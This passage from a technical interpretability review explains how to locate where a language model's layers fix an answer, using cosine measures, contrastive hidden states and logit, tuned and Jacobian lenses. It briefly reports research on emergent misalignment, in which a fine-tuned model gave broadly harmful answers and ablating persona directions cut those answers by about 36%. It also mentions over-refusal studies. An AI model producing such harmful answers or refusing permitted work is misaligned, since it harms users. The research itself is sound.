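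In the most striking case, OLMo's layer 16 barely turns the state, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over the ten datasets and reduced the model to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The paper's tentative explanation is that later layers amplify the small change, as in its proof.

They also report that the cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Even a good measure with a little noise would often miss the exact rank among 28 layers, so their figure for substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative. Removing a layer is also an imperfect standard, because the layers above it then receive states unlike those they were trained on.

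The cosine scores were much the same across datasets, but the effects of removing a layer varied. Removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems. Removing Mistral's layer 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on the maths problems and lowered it by about 6% on the coding problems. Because the cosine scores hardly change between maths and code, they are unlikely to show where the model uses a particular piece of information, such as a user's opinion.

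### Updates that the next layer reverses

A large update can also be short-lived, because the next layer may partly reverse it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between different layers' updates over roughly 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4. For layers further apart, the cosines were mostly zero or positive, as expected if layers simply build on one another. The negative cosines between adjacent layers were strongest in the first two-thirds of the network and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

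Two random vectors with thousands of entries almost never have a cosine as far from zero as −0.2. With 4,096 entries, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's states, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so even −0.1 is six standard deviations from zero. Real updates are not random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also drew pairs of updates independently from the two layers' actual outputs. By that stricter comparison, a typical case was still about three standard deviations out.

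To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, they scaled the first layer's update up or down before passing it on. As they made this update larger, the second layer's update opposed it more strongly, and the relationship was almost linear. When they removed the first layer's update entirely, the second layer's update pointed partly in the direction of the missing one, which would offset some of the loss.

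The correction is also selective. Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation of the second layer to estimate its effect on the fifty strongest directions in the first layer's update, which accounted for a little over 15% of that update's variance. The second layer cancelled some of these directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

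The norm of a layer's update includes changes that the next layer may undo. If two successive updates have norm 1 and a cosine of −0.2, together they move the state by √(2 − 0.4) ≈ 1.26, compared with 1.41 if they were at right angles and 2 if they pointed the same way. It therefore helps to measure the net change over two or more layers, ‖h(l+2) − h(l)‖, as well as each layer's update. A layer whose update is large but has little net effect two layers later is a poor candidate for the layer at which the output is determined.

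### Large numbers that distort the result

The cosine is a sum with one term for each entry of the vectors, so a few very large entries can outweigh all the rest. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each entry contributed to the average cosine between random pairs of tokens in four early transformers whose states had 768 entries. In one of the later layers of XLNet, a single entry contributed more than 99%. In the last layer, one entry had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation below 1.

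These entries were dominant, but setting them to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet changed the predicted probabilities very little.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared different tokens at the same layer, but the same arithmetic applies to the states before and after a layer. If layer 1 of the toy model adds 49 to n instead of 4, the output stays the same, but layer 3's score falls from 0.069 to 0.0008 because the states before and after it both point almost entirely along n.

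The remedy that worked best in their tests was to standardise each entry by subtracting its average over many texts and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every entry varies on the same scale. Doing this separately for each layer also removes any change the layer makes to every text alike, which is useful here because such a change can't carry the user's opinion. Subtracting the average alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries also varied a lot. Another option is to replace the entries of each vector with their ranks before comparing the vectors. If either treatment changes the order of the layers, the original order probably reflected a few large entries.

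Some positions also have unusually large states. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report that the norm at the first position of Llama 3.1 8B spikes to 310 times the normal level at layer 2. An average over all positions can therefore mostly reflect that one token. Leaving it out loses no information about the opinion when both prompts in a pair begin with the same token, because the state there depends only on that token.

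The last layer needs a separate check because some software returns its state after the final normalisation instead of before it. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because the final normalisation had altered it so drastically. In the toy model, RMSNorm would turn the final state (−4, 1, 5) into about (−1.1, 0.3, 1.3). Subtracting the state after layer 3 from this would give layer 4 an apparent update with norm 3.9 instead of 2. Layer 4 would also appear to weaken the preference for the wrong answer, when it actually doubled that preference. To avoid this, one can record the state before the final normalisation, or confirm that adding the last layer's attention and feed-forward outputs to its input gives the recorded result.

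### Comparing whole sets of states

Some measures describe a layer by the states of many prompts at once. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is one of the most common. Let H be a table with one row for each prompt's state at one layer, and K the same table for another layer, both with the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(H, K) = ‖KᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖KᵀK‖),

where the norm of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1, and it is high if prompts that are close together at one layer are also close together at the other.

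CKA ignores any rotation or reflection that applies to all the states. If a layer reversed the sign of a in the toy model for every prompt, it would change every answer, but the CKA between its input and output would be exactly 1.

High values are also expected because each state contains all the earlier updates. Gahtan and colleagues combined the CKA values between all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all the layers' states are perfectly similar and equals the number of layers if they are unrelated. They calculated that a model with L layers would score 2L/(L + 1) if its updates were equally varied and unrelated to one another. For 32 layers, that is only 1.94. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured scored lower still, which they attribute largely to correlations between updates. Untrained models with random weights scored in the same low range, so a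 low effective depth is not evidence that most of a model's layers are idle.

Another popular measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. Points along a curved line, for example, have an intrinsic dimension of 1. Estimates from hidden states usually rise in the early layers and fall later, and researchers have interpreted the peak as a phase in which the model forms abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer argue against this interpretation. The layers of almost all neural networks are Lipschitz functions, which can stretch distances only by a limited factor and therefore can't increase the dimension of a set. A rising estimate must reflect something other than a rise in intrinsic dimension, and they found that the estimates closely followed how evenly the variation among states is spread over different directions.

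Neither measure can locate the source of a single answer, because both describe a collection of prompts.

### What the measures can find

Despite these problems, the change measures find layers that a model can do without. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They chose a number of layers to remove, n, and computed the angular distance between the state entering each layer and the state n layers later, at the final position of many texts. They removed the n consecutive layers with the smallest distance and joined the remaining ones. They then gave some of the models a little extra training to repair the damage.

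Removing more layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, until accuracy collapsed to chance. The collapse came after removing about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Most of the removable layers were deep, but the last layer had to stay.

To see how much the angles contributed, Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, without measuring anything. In Llama 2 70B with no extra training, this rule made accuracy fall quickly towards chance, so choosing layers by angle worked better. After extra training, the two methods performed about equally well. Similarly, when Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, even a random choice was competitive after retraining. The choice mattered again when they removed half the layers. On a scale where 0 is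 chance and 100 is perfect, those retrained models scored 20.5 for random removal, 31.2 for the cosine score and 42.2 when the researchers chose layers by their measured effect on accuracy.

Which layers can be removed also depends on the task. Llama 2 70B got worse at GSM8K and at HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues took this as initial evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for knowledge. But the measure used to choose layers may partly explain the result. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by their effect on accuracy, Llama 3 8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers.

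The relative update also has some support. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied two small models that combine ordinary attention with alternatives that need less computation. The correlation between a layer's relative update and the accuracy lost by disabling it was 0.55 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.27 in Falcon-H1-0.5B. The higher correlation was calculated from only 24 layers. The first layer had a relative update of 1.98, while the others averaged between 0.5 and 0.6, and disabling it did the second-most damage of any layer. That layer may account for much of the correlation.

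The main advantage of the cosine score is speed. One pass over the texts gives the score for every layer, whereas testing by removal takes a separate pass for each layer. Hinostroza and colleagues took about nine minutes to choose a quarter of Llama 3 8B's layers to remove using the cosine score, and 4.6 hours using accuracy. Running the slower tests only on the layers that change the state most would save time, but in OLMo it would have excluded layer 16.

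## Comparing the states of two prompts layer by layer

The measures in the previous section follow a single run, so they cannot separate changes that concern the user's opinion from everything else a layer does. Comparing runs on two prompts that differ only in the opinion helps, because subtracting one state from the other cancels whatever the runs share. The difference comes from the opinion or from the words that express it.

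### Onset and peak

Let h(l) and h′(l) be the states at the same position after layer l in the two runs. The distance between them is

D(l) = ‖h(l) − h′(l)‖.

In the toy model, the distances after the four layers are 0, 1, 4.12 and 8.06. The *onset* is the first layer where the distance exceeds what an irrelevant change would produce, and the *peak* is the layer where it is largest. The two can be far apart, so it is best to report them separately. Here the onset is layer 2, which brought the opinion to the final position. The peak is layer 4, which applied the same rule in both runs and did not use b, so the peak shows only where the network ends.

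In a real model the distance is almost never exactly zero. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a little weight, so a difference anywhere in the prompt reaches the final position, however faintly, after layer 1. The onset therefore needs a baseline, and harmless paraphrases can supply one. Suppose that any change of wording shifts n by 0.3 at layer 1 of the toy model, whether or not it expresses an opinion:

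| Distance after | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion pair | 0.30 | 1.04 | 4.13 | 8.07 |
| Paraphrase pair | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.74 | 3.83 | 7.77 |

The onset is layer 2 again with the baseline, but would be layer 1 without it. The opinion's own effect has size 1, but the excess is 0.74 because lengths of vectors at right angles don't simply add. Subtracting the squared distances would give the right figure here (1.09 − 0.09 = 1), but only because wording and opinion change different numbers. With real prompts, the excess should also be clearly larger than its variation from question to question, and stay so for several layers.

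### Aligning the prompts

The two states must come from the same position. Many models encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so moving a word can change its state without changing its meaning. *StateSwap* (2026) compares the states that two instructions produce for the same multiple-choice question. It uses instructions with equal numbers of tokens so that the token whose state it reads has the same index in both prompts.

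Small differences between prompts can produce large distances between their states. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) found that in Microsoft's Phi-2, "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" were about 68 apart at the final position after layer 20. "The hot dog was" and "the hot dog was", which differ only in a capital letter, were about 40 apart. A mismatch at the first token is especially bad because that token's state after layer 8 was about twenty times as long as the others. Starting both prompts with the same few words avoids this.

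A mismatch in the last token is just as harmful. Tuomi compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture. When both ended in "dull", their last-token states were 3 to 5 apart after layer 1. When one ended in "boring" instead, the distance was about 30.

How similar two prompts' hidden states are on a single question depends partly on the content of that question. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) therefore averages the similarity over many questions. It measures behaviour on a separate set, so any correlation between similarity and behaviour cannot come from using the same questions for both.

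### Choosing the baseline

As in input–output testing, the paraphrases should match the edit in the number of tokens changed. Yang and colleagues kept the closest paraphrase that did not exceed that number, so their paraphrases tended to change slightly fewer tokens than the edit did. This lenient baseline makes their null results more convincing, but it may have exaggerated the one effect that remained, the effect of colourful language. In a comparison of hidden states, paraphrases that change too little make the onset look earlier than it is.

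Paraphrasing a prompt can change the model's answer, so the paraphrases are also worth checking. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B the same counting task in five wordings. The model answered 14 with the original wording, 8 with two others, and 10, the correct answer, with the remaining two. Its internal states differed too. Paraphrases like these would raise the baseline and could hide a real onset.

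Some studies use a coarser baseline. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared randomly chosen pairs of normal queries with pairs of one normal and one malicious query. It averaged the cosine similarity of the final states at each layer and looked for the layer where the two curves separate. The paper calls this gap direct evidence of functioning "safety layers", but it is evidence only that the states distinguish malicious queries from normal ones, the weakest of the four senses of "determined". The gap could also partly reflect vocabulary that malicious queries share.

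### How the distance grows in real models

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements. It covers three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL), with three datasets of 1,000 to 1,920 items for each group. The texts varied in emotion, writing style and the numbers they mentioned, and the images varied in emotion, artistic style and the number of people shown.

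In the main comparison, each item appeared with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" Cheng and Kriegeskorte recorded the state at the final position after every layer and computed

Σ ‖h_B − h_A‖² / Σ ‖h_A‖²,

where A and B are the two questions and the sums run over all items. This ratio was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² in the early layers and grew almost steadily to between 10⁻¹ and 1 at the top. Because the distances are squared, the states were roughly 1–10% of their own length apart at first and 32–100% at the end.

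The curve rose with depth for all six models and all six kinds of prompt pair. The change was largest when question A was unrelated to the item, as with "What is the capital of France?", and smallest when both questions asked about the same attribute ("Does this text express joy?" and "Does this text express sadness?"). The choice of pair therefore affects the curve's height but not its general shape. If the states of almost any two prompts differ most near the top layer, a peak there is very weak evidence about where a particular piece of information took effect.

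This growth is expected because, once two states differ, every later layer works on different inputs and usually adds different updates. States near the top must also produce the next token, so they will differ if the answers do. Reading the states at a position where the model predicts the same token for both prompts can reduce this second effect. Tuomi did this with "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", after which the model predicts "is" in both cases. At "Japan", the difference between the late states reflected words about places on one side and money on the other. One token later, it mostly reflected the names of cities and currencies, which are the answers.

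### What kind of change a prompt makes

Because a distance does not show how the states differ, Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked for a single rule that would turn the states for question A into those for question B. They fitted five increasingly flexible types of rule at each layer and tested them on items left out of the fitting. In the formulas, x is the state for question A, and a and b are the average states for A and B.

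| Map | Formula | Same count as the real state for B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: add the same vector to every state | b + (x − a) | 4 of 7 |
| Rotate or reflect, then scale all axes equally | b + c(x − a)Q | 6 of 7 |
| Rotate or reflect, then scale each axis separately | b + (x − a)QD | 6 of 7 |
| Affine: mix the axes with any matrix | b + (x − a)M | 7 of 7 |
| Nonlinear: apply a small neural network | b + g(x − a) | 7 of 7 |

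Translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. The affine map explained the second-largest share, mostly in the middle and later layers. So in early layers, much of the distance between two prompts is a shift that is the same for every item.

To test whether these maps reproduced the model's behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model on question A, replaced the final-position state at one layer with the mapped state, and let the model continue. They scored whether the answer addressed question B and whether it was correct. Translation alone often steered the model towards question B, and each more flexible map brought the answers closer to those the model gave with the real state for B inserted. The affine map was the simplest map that came close to restoring the arrangement of states that question B produces, and the nonlinear map was only slightly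 better.

The last column of the table comes from seven published examples with LLaVA-OneVision, at layer 22 of 28. Question A was whether an image contained people, and question B was how many. Translation turned some answers of "yes" into the right kind of number but left two answers of "no" unchanged. In five examples with Qwen3-VL, translation never produced a count, while the affine map always gave the same count as inserting the real state for B. These examples are illustrations, not a random sample. Inserting the real state is also an imperfect standard of comparison, because it replaces only one position at one layer and the rest of the context still comes from question A.

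Another set of examples shows how a state can hold information that the model isn't about to use. When question A was "What is the capital of France?", LLaVA answered "Paris". After translation, it answered "two" for image after image. After rotation and scaling, it gave the same count as it did from the real state on five of the seven images. Both maps apply the same rule to every image, so neither can supply the count for a particular image. The state for the France question therefore probably already held some information about the number of people, in directions that the later layers did not use as a count, even after translation.

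Cheng and Kriegeskorte also fitted the maps to reworded versions of question B and tested them on the original wording. With Llama 3 8B, these maps did nearly as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. With LLaVA, they came close only in the deeper layers. Differences between two prompts therefore depend more on wording in early layers than in later ones, which is another reason to subtract a paraphrase baseline before reporting an early onset.

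### How the choice of distance changes the conclusion

Large numbers common to both runs cancel in the raw distance. If n were 50 in the toy model, the distance after layer 2 would still be 1, but 1 minus the cosine similarity would fall from 0.019 to 0.0002. But raw distance tends to grow with the length of the states, so comparing it across layers requires dividing by that length. This division isn't needed when comparing it with the paraphrase distance at the same layer, because both are on the same scale.

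A bigger choice is whether to compare the states at all, or the predictions that the logit lens reads from them. The lens gives a probability for each answer at each layer, and one can measure how far these probabilities diverge between the runs. In the toy model, this gives a different onset:

| After | Distance between states | Lens probability of right answer, plain run | Opinion run |
|---|---|---|---|
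| Layer 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Layer 3 | 4.12 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Layer 4 | 8.06 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

The states diverge at layer 2, but the lens predictions do not diverge until layer 3. The predictions can never diverge before the states do, because identical states give identical predictions, but they can diverge much later or not at all.

In Phi-2, the lens mostly ranks common words such as "not" and "more" highest in the middle layers for both "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was". When Tuomi subtracted one state from the other and applied the unembedding to the difference, words such as "crispy" and "delicious" appeared from layer 8 on. These words were almost entirely missing from the lens's top twenty for either prompt until after layer 24. This method still misses any part of the difference that does not line up with a token, and Tuomi cautions that information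 missing from the readout may still be in the state.

### Does framing act only in the last layers?

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew a strong conclusion from lens readings that diverged in late layers. They rewrote decision prompts about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles without changing the facts. One rewrite emphasised certain values, another stressed short- or long-term consequences, and a third made the language more vivid. They counted how often the rewrites changed the decisions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

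| Share of decisions that changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values (paraphrase) | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time (paraphrase) | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness (paraphrase) | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid language changed no more decisions than a paraphrase did, so by this measure it had no effect. The other two framings did have an effect, and Hwang and colleagues used the logit lens to locate it. At each layer, they measured how much the framing shifted the model's preference between the two options. They compared the average shift in cases where the decision flipped with the average in cases where it did not. The difference between these averages stayed near zero until the last few layers. They took this to suggest that "framing does not alter the model's intermediate semantic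 representations".

That doesn't follow. After layer 2 of the toy model, the lens shows no shift in preference either, although the state already contains the opinion that will reverse the answer. The gap also compares flipped cases with unflipped ones, so if framing changed the middle-layer preference equally in both, the gap would be zero even though the lens had detected a change. The paper also reports an exception, value framing, for which the gap began to open modestly in the middle of the network.

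Hwang and colleagues' method for reducing framing effects offers a more direct test. It combines an instruction to rely on core values, a vector added to the hidden state, and the removal of four directions from that state. They obtained the four directions by subtracting the states for unframed prompts from those for prompts with time or vividness framing. In Llama, they did this at layer 22 of 32, which they chose partly because of the raw distance between the states of flipped and unflipped decisions at that layer. The lens gap was still close to zero there.

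With the full method, time framing flipped 13.3% of Llama's decisions. Without the removal of the four directions, it flipped 45.6%. For value framing, which was not used to choose the directions, leaving out this step barely changed the rate (11.9% instead of 12.8%). The states at layer 22 therefore seem to differ in ways that matter for the decision, well before the lens shows it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the 45.6% is higher than the 30.2% for the untreated model, so the removal may partly have corrected a disturbance from the rest of the method. The ablation also does not compare this removal with removing four random directions.

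Other studies support the same conclusion, some more strongly than others. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, rewrote 653 messages about emotional problems in five framings. Probes on hidden states at all depths predicted how strongly a model interpreted the user's feelings, with accuracies of about 0.52 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. But the probes used the states at the last token of the reply, after the model had already written the interpretation. A simple classifier given only the words of the prompt also reached 0.89 to 0.94. Both limitations make the study weak evidence about when framing takes effect.

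*It's How You Ask* (2026) used activation patching on 1,034 pairs of prompts with different gender-associated wording. Replacing hidden states changed the output most in layers 0 to 7 of 28, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wording affects the output only in the final layers.

The token position at which states were measured may explain much of the disagreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025) disrupted a model's processing of a political frame and then restored individual states. The original answer came back after restoring early states at the last token of the subject or late states at the last token of the prompt. Measuring only the final position, as Hwang and colleagues did, would have revealed only the late states.

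### Reading the same text under two system prompts

Once two runs generate different answers, their tokens no longer match and neither do their states. Having the model read the same text in both runs avoids this. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) generated a response under a neutral system prompt, the opening instruction that sets a model's role. Qwen2.5 14B then read that response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Nadaf checked that the response tokens were identical and averaged the difference between the two sets of states over those tokens, so the result reflects who the model takes to be speaking rather than what the speaker says.

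The response can still start at a different position if one system prompt is longer, so the two prompts should have the same number of tokens. Nadaf also used contrasts in style and topic, which serve much the same purpose as a paraphrase baseline. The directions for style were more alike across four subjects, including medicine and code, than those for the reckless and cautious speakers, so consistency across subjects was not enough to show that a direction represented recklessness. About 82% of the directions shared by the speaker contrasts lay outside those shared by the style contrasts, which is a more useful result.

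The same design would work for the user's opinion. One would take the model's answer to the plain prompt, place it after both prompts, and compare the states token by token. But the model might never have written that answer under the opinion prompt. A model that encodes the context differently also doesn't necessarily behave differently, so the directions need a causal test. Nadaf ran one on a version of the model that had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice. Removing the directions while it answered eliminated about 36% of the harmful answers, whereas removing random directions eliminated none.

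A small change to the toy model shows why such a test is necessary. If layer 3 added 2 to *a* regardless of *b*, the distances would be 0, 1, 1 and 1. The onset would still be layer 2, and the model would give the right answer in both runs.

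## Reading the model's prediction at each layer

The distance between two hidden states shows that two runs have diverged, but not whether the difference favours one answer over another. A lens turns the hidden state after any layer into a prediction of the next token, as if the model had stopped there. It can show at which layer an answer becomes readable and whether later layers keep it.

### The logit lens

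A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*. The method relies on the residual stream. The last state equals the state after layer l plus all the later updates, so the model's final scores are

U · norm( h(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(L) ),

where U is the unembedding, norm is the final normalisation, L is the number of layers and u(k) is the update of layer k. The logit lens sets the later updates to zero:

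lens(l) = softmax( U · norm(h(l)) ).

The lens requires no training. At the last layer it leaves out no later updates, so it must reproduce the model's output exactly. Comparing the two is a good test of the code. A mismatch often means the software had already normalised the last state.

In the toy model's opinion run, the lens reads only a, which is 0, 0, −2 and −4 after layers 1 to 4. The lens therefore first shows the wrong answer at layer 3, although the opinion reaches b at layer 2.

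In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, many intermediate readings made sense. When the text broke off at "an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before it showed the correct "oregressive". The architecture does not guarantee readable intermediate states. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would then show nonsense. This is less likely because the residual stream passes each state on unchanged unless a layer adds to it, and because weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

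In another example from the same post, the prompt repeated an earlier phrase up to the word "plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word became the lens's top prediction surprisingly late, in the last few layers. Attention may have copied the word to the final position only in those layers, or the word may have arrived earlier in a form that the unembedding could not decode. The lens cannot distinguish these possibilities.

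### The tuned lens

The plain lens works less well on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the latest input token.

Even plausible readings can be biased towards certain tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

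KL(p‖q) = Σ p · log₂(p/q),

which is zero if the two distributions are the same. For most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B it was around 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final predictions of the models Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure, although one model is 75 times as large as the other.

One cause is that the later updates may not average zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector in every run, the plain lens always leaves it out. The tuned lens makes up for this with a learned constant, c(l). It also multiplies the state by a learned matrix, A(l), because different layers may represent the same information in different directions:

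tuned lens(l) = softmax( U · norm( A(l)·h(l) + c(l) ) ).

Each layer's correction initially leaves the plain lens unchanged. Training then adjusts A and c, but not the model, to reduce KL(final prediction ‖ lens prediction), averaged over many tokens. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on eight graphics cards. Because the target is the model's own prediction and not the true next word, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that are missing from the model.

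The tuned lens had much less bias, and its predictions were closer to the model's final predictions throughout the network. A lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, with predictions that were worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. An investigator can therefore often reuse an existing lens.

The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with tuned lenses in an exploratory check on 100 prompts and found no sign of a significant difference.

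### What a learned correction can add

In the toy model, the final value of a is 4 − 8b in both runs, a rule that a learned matrix and constant can express exactly. If half the training prompts contain the opinion, a tuned lens for layer 2 will therefore read −4 in the opinion run, although a is still 0 and layer 3 has not yet been applied. The lens shows an answer that could be predicted from the state but that the model has not yet computed.

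A tuned lens can also rely on information that the model never uses. In a variant of the model, layer 2 still records the opinion in b, but layer 3 ignores b and reads the opinion directly from the prompt with its own attention head. The hidden states and outputs are the same as before, so training produces the same tuned lens, which again reads −4 after layer 2. But changing b at that point would not affect the variant's answer.

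The Jacobian lens avoids this problem by measuring effects instead of correlations. Its developers, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computed how much each number in the final state changes when one slightly changes each number in the state after layer l. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. They averaged it over a thousand prompts to get J(l), and defined

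Jacobian lens(l) = softmax( U · norm( J(l)·h(l) ) ).

The plain lens is the special case in which J leaves the state unchanged. Raising b by 1 after layer 2 lowers the final a by 8 in the original toy model but has no effect in the variant.

| Reading of a in the opinion run | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, either model | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Tuned lens, either model | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
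| Jacobian lens, original | 0 | −8 | −4 | −4 |
| Jacobian lens, variant | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The −8 overshoots the true final value because slopes leave out the constant that layer 3 adds in every run. Still, only the Jacobian lens distinguishes the two models.

How much this matters in real models is less clear. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the state that most influenced the tuned lens, then erased them one at a time from the model's states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model also uses when processing ordinary text, though it doesn't rule out exceptions for particular pieces of information. Gurnee and colleagues found that, on prompts that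 require an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output instead of showing the step. They consider it less useful than the plain lens for studying internal computation.

Other researchers have had mixed results with the Jacobian lens. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the plain lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. But *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on the much larger Qwen 3.6 27B. Even in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the network. All three lenses work mainly with single tokens, a limitation that Barez and colleagues point out. When Gurnee and colleagues studied a text about blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed only the fragment "black".

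It therefore makes sense to start with the plain lens and then repeat the analysis with a tuned one. If the tuned lens shows the answer several layers earlier than the plain lens does, the states in between may be enough to predict the answer without yet containing it in the form the unembedding uses.

### When a prediction has settled

By the definition given earlier, an answer settles at the first layer after which the top token never changes. This definition does not depend on how confident the prediction is. One can also track the rank of the eventual answer at each layer, which shows whether it was second or ten-thousandth before it reached the top. Another option is to measure the divergence between each layer's prediction and the final one.

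In the toy model's opinion run, the KL divergence from the final prediction is 1.00, 1.00, 0.02 and 0 bits after layers 1 to 4. The prediction settles at layer 3 with a threshold of 0.1 bits, and at layer 4 with a threshold of 0.01 bits. Any measure of where a prediction settles should therefore come with results for several thresholds.

KL divergence also has no upper limit, which is a problem in early layers. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* computes it from lists of the top tokens only, and assigns a probability of one in a billion to any token missing from a list. Suppose the final prediction gives a token 90% and an early layer's list lacks it. That token alone contributes about 27 bits, but would contribute only 18 if the assumed probability were one in a million. The paper's settling depths don't depend on this choice, but they come from only nine prompts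 per model.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem. It compares both distributions with their average, m, and always lies between 0 and 1 bit:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the prediction at each layer to measure how late each token settles when a model reasons in writing. They take the lowest divergence so far at each layer, and count a token as settled once this value is 0.5 or less. They intend this as a strict test, but the lowest value so far can't rise when the divergence does. If the divergences at six layers were 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0, the token would count as settled at layer 2, although its divergence stays below 0.5 only from layer 5. It may be useful to know when a prediction first comes close to the final one, but the prediction can still move away after that, so this doesn't measure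 when it settles.

Reporting both the first and the last crossing solves this. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports both for the rank of the token the model finally predicts, using the tuned lens. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. The last crossings showed a similar pattern.

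The layer at which a token becomes the model's top prediction also depends heavily on the token's position in the answer. When Pythia correctly recalled a three-token fact, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The third token is easy to predict once the model has written "New York".

Some evidence suggests that settling depth reflects a property of the model. Belrose and colleagues compared each question's settling depth with how late in training Pythia 12B had fixed its answer. With the tuned lens, questions that settled in later layers tended to be ones the model had learned later. This held on all 11 tasks, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the plain lens, the correlation was negative on two tasks, so a late settling layer under that lens can be a fault of the lens.

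### Early guesses of frequent tokens

Gupta and colleagues describe prediction as "guess, then refine". They gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and recorded the tuned lens's top token at every layer. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% in the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of these early guesses.

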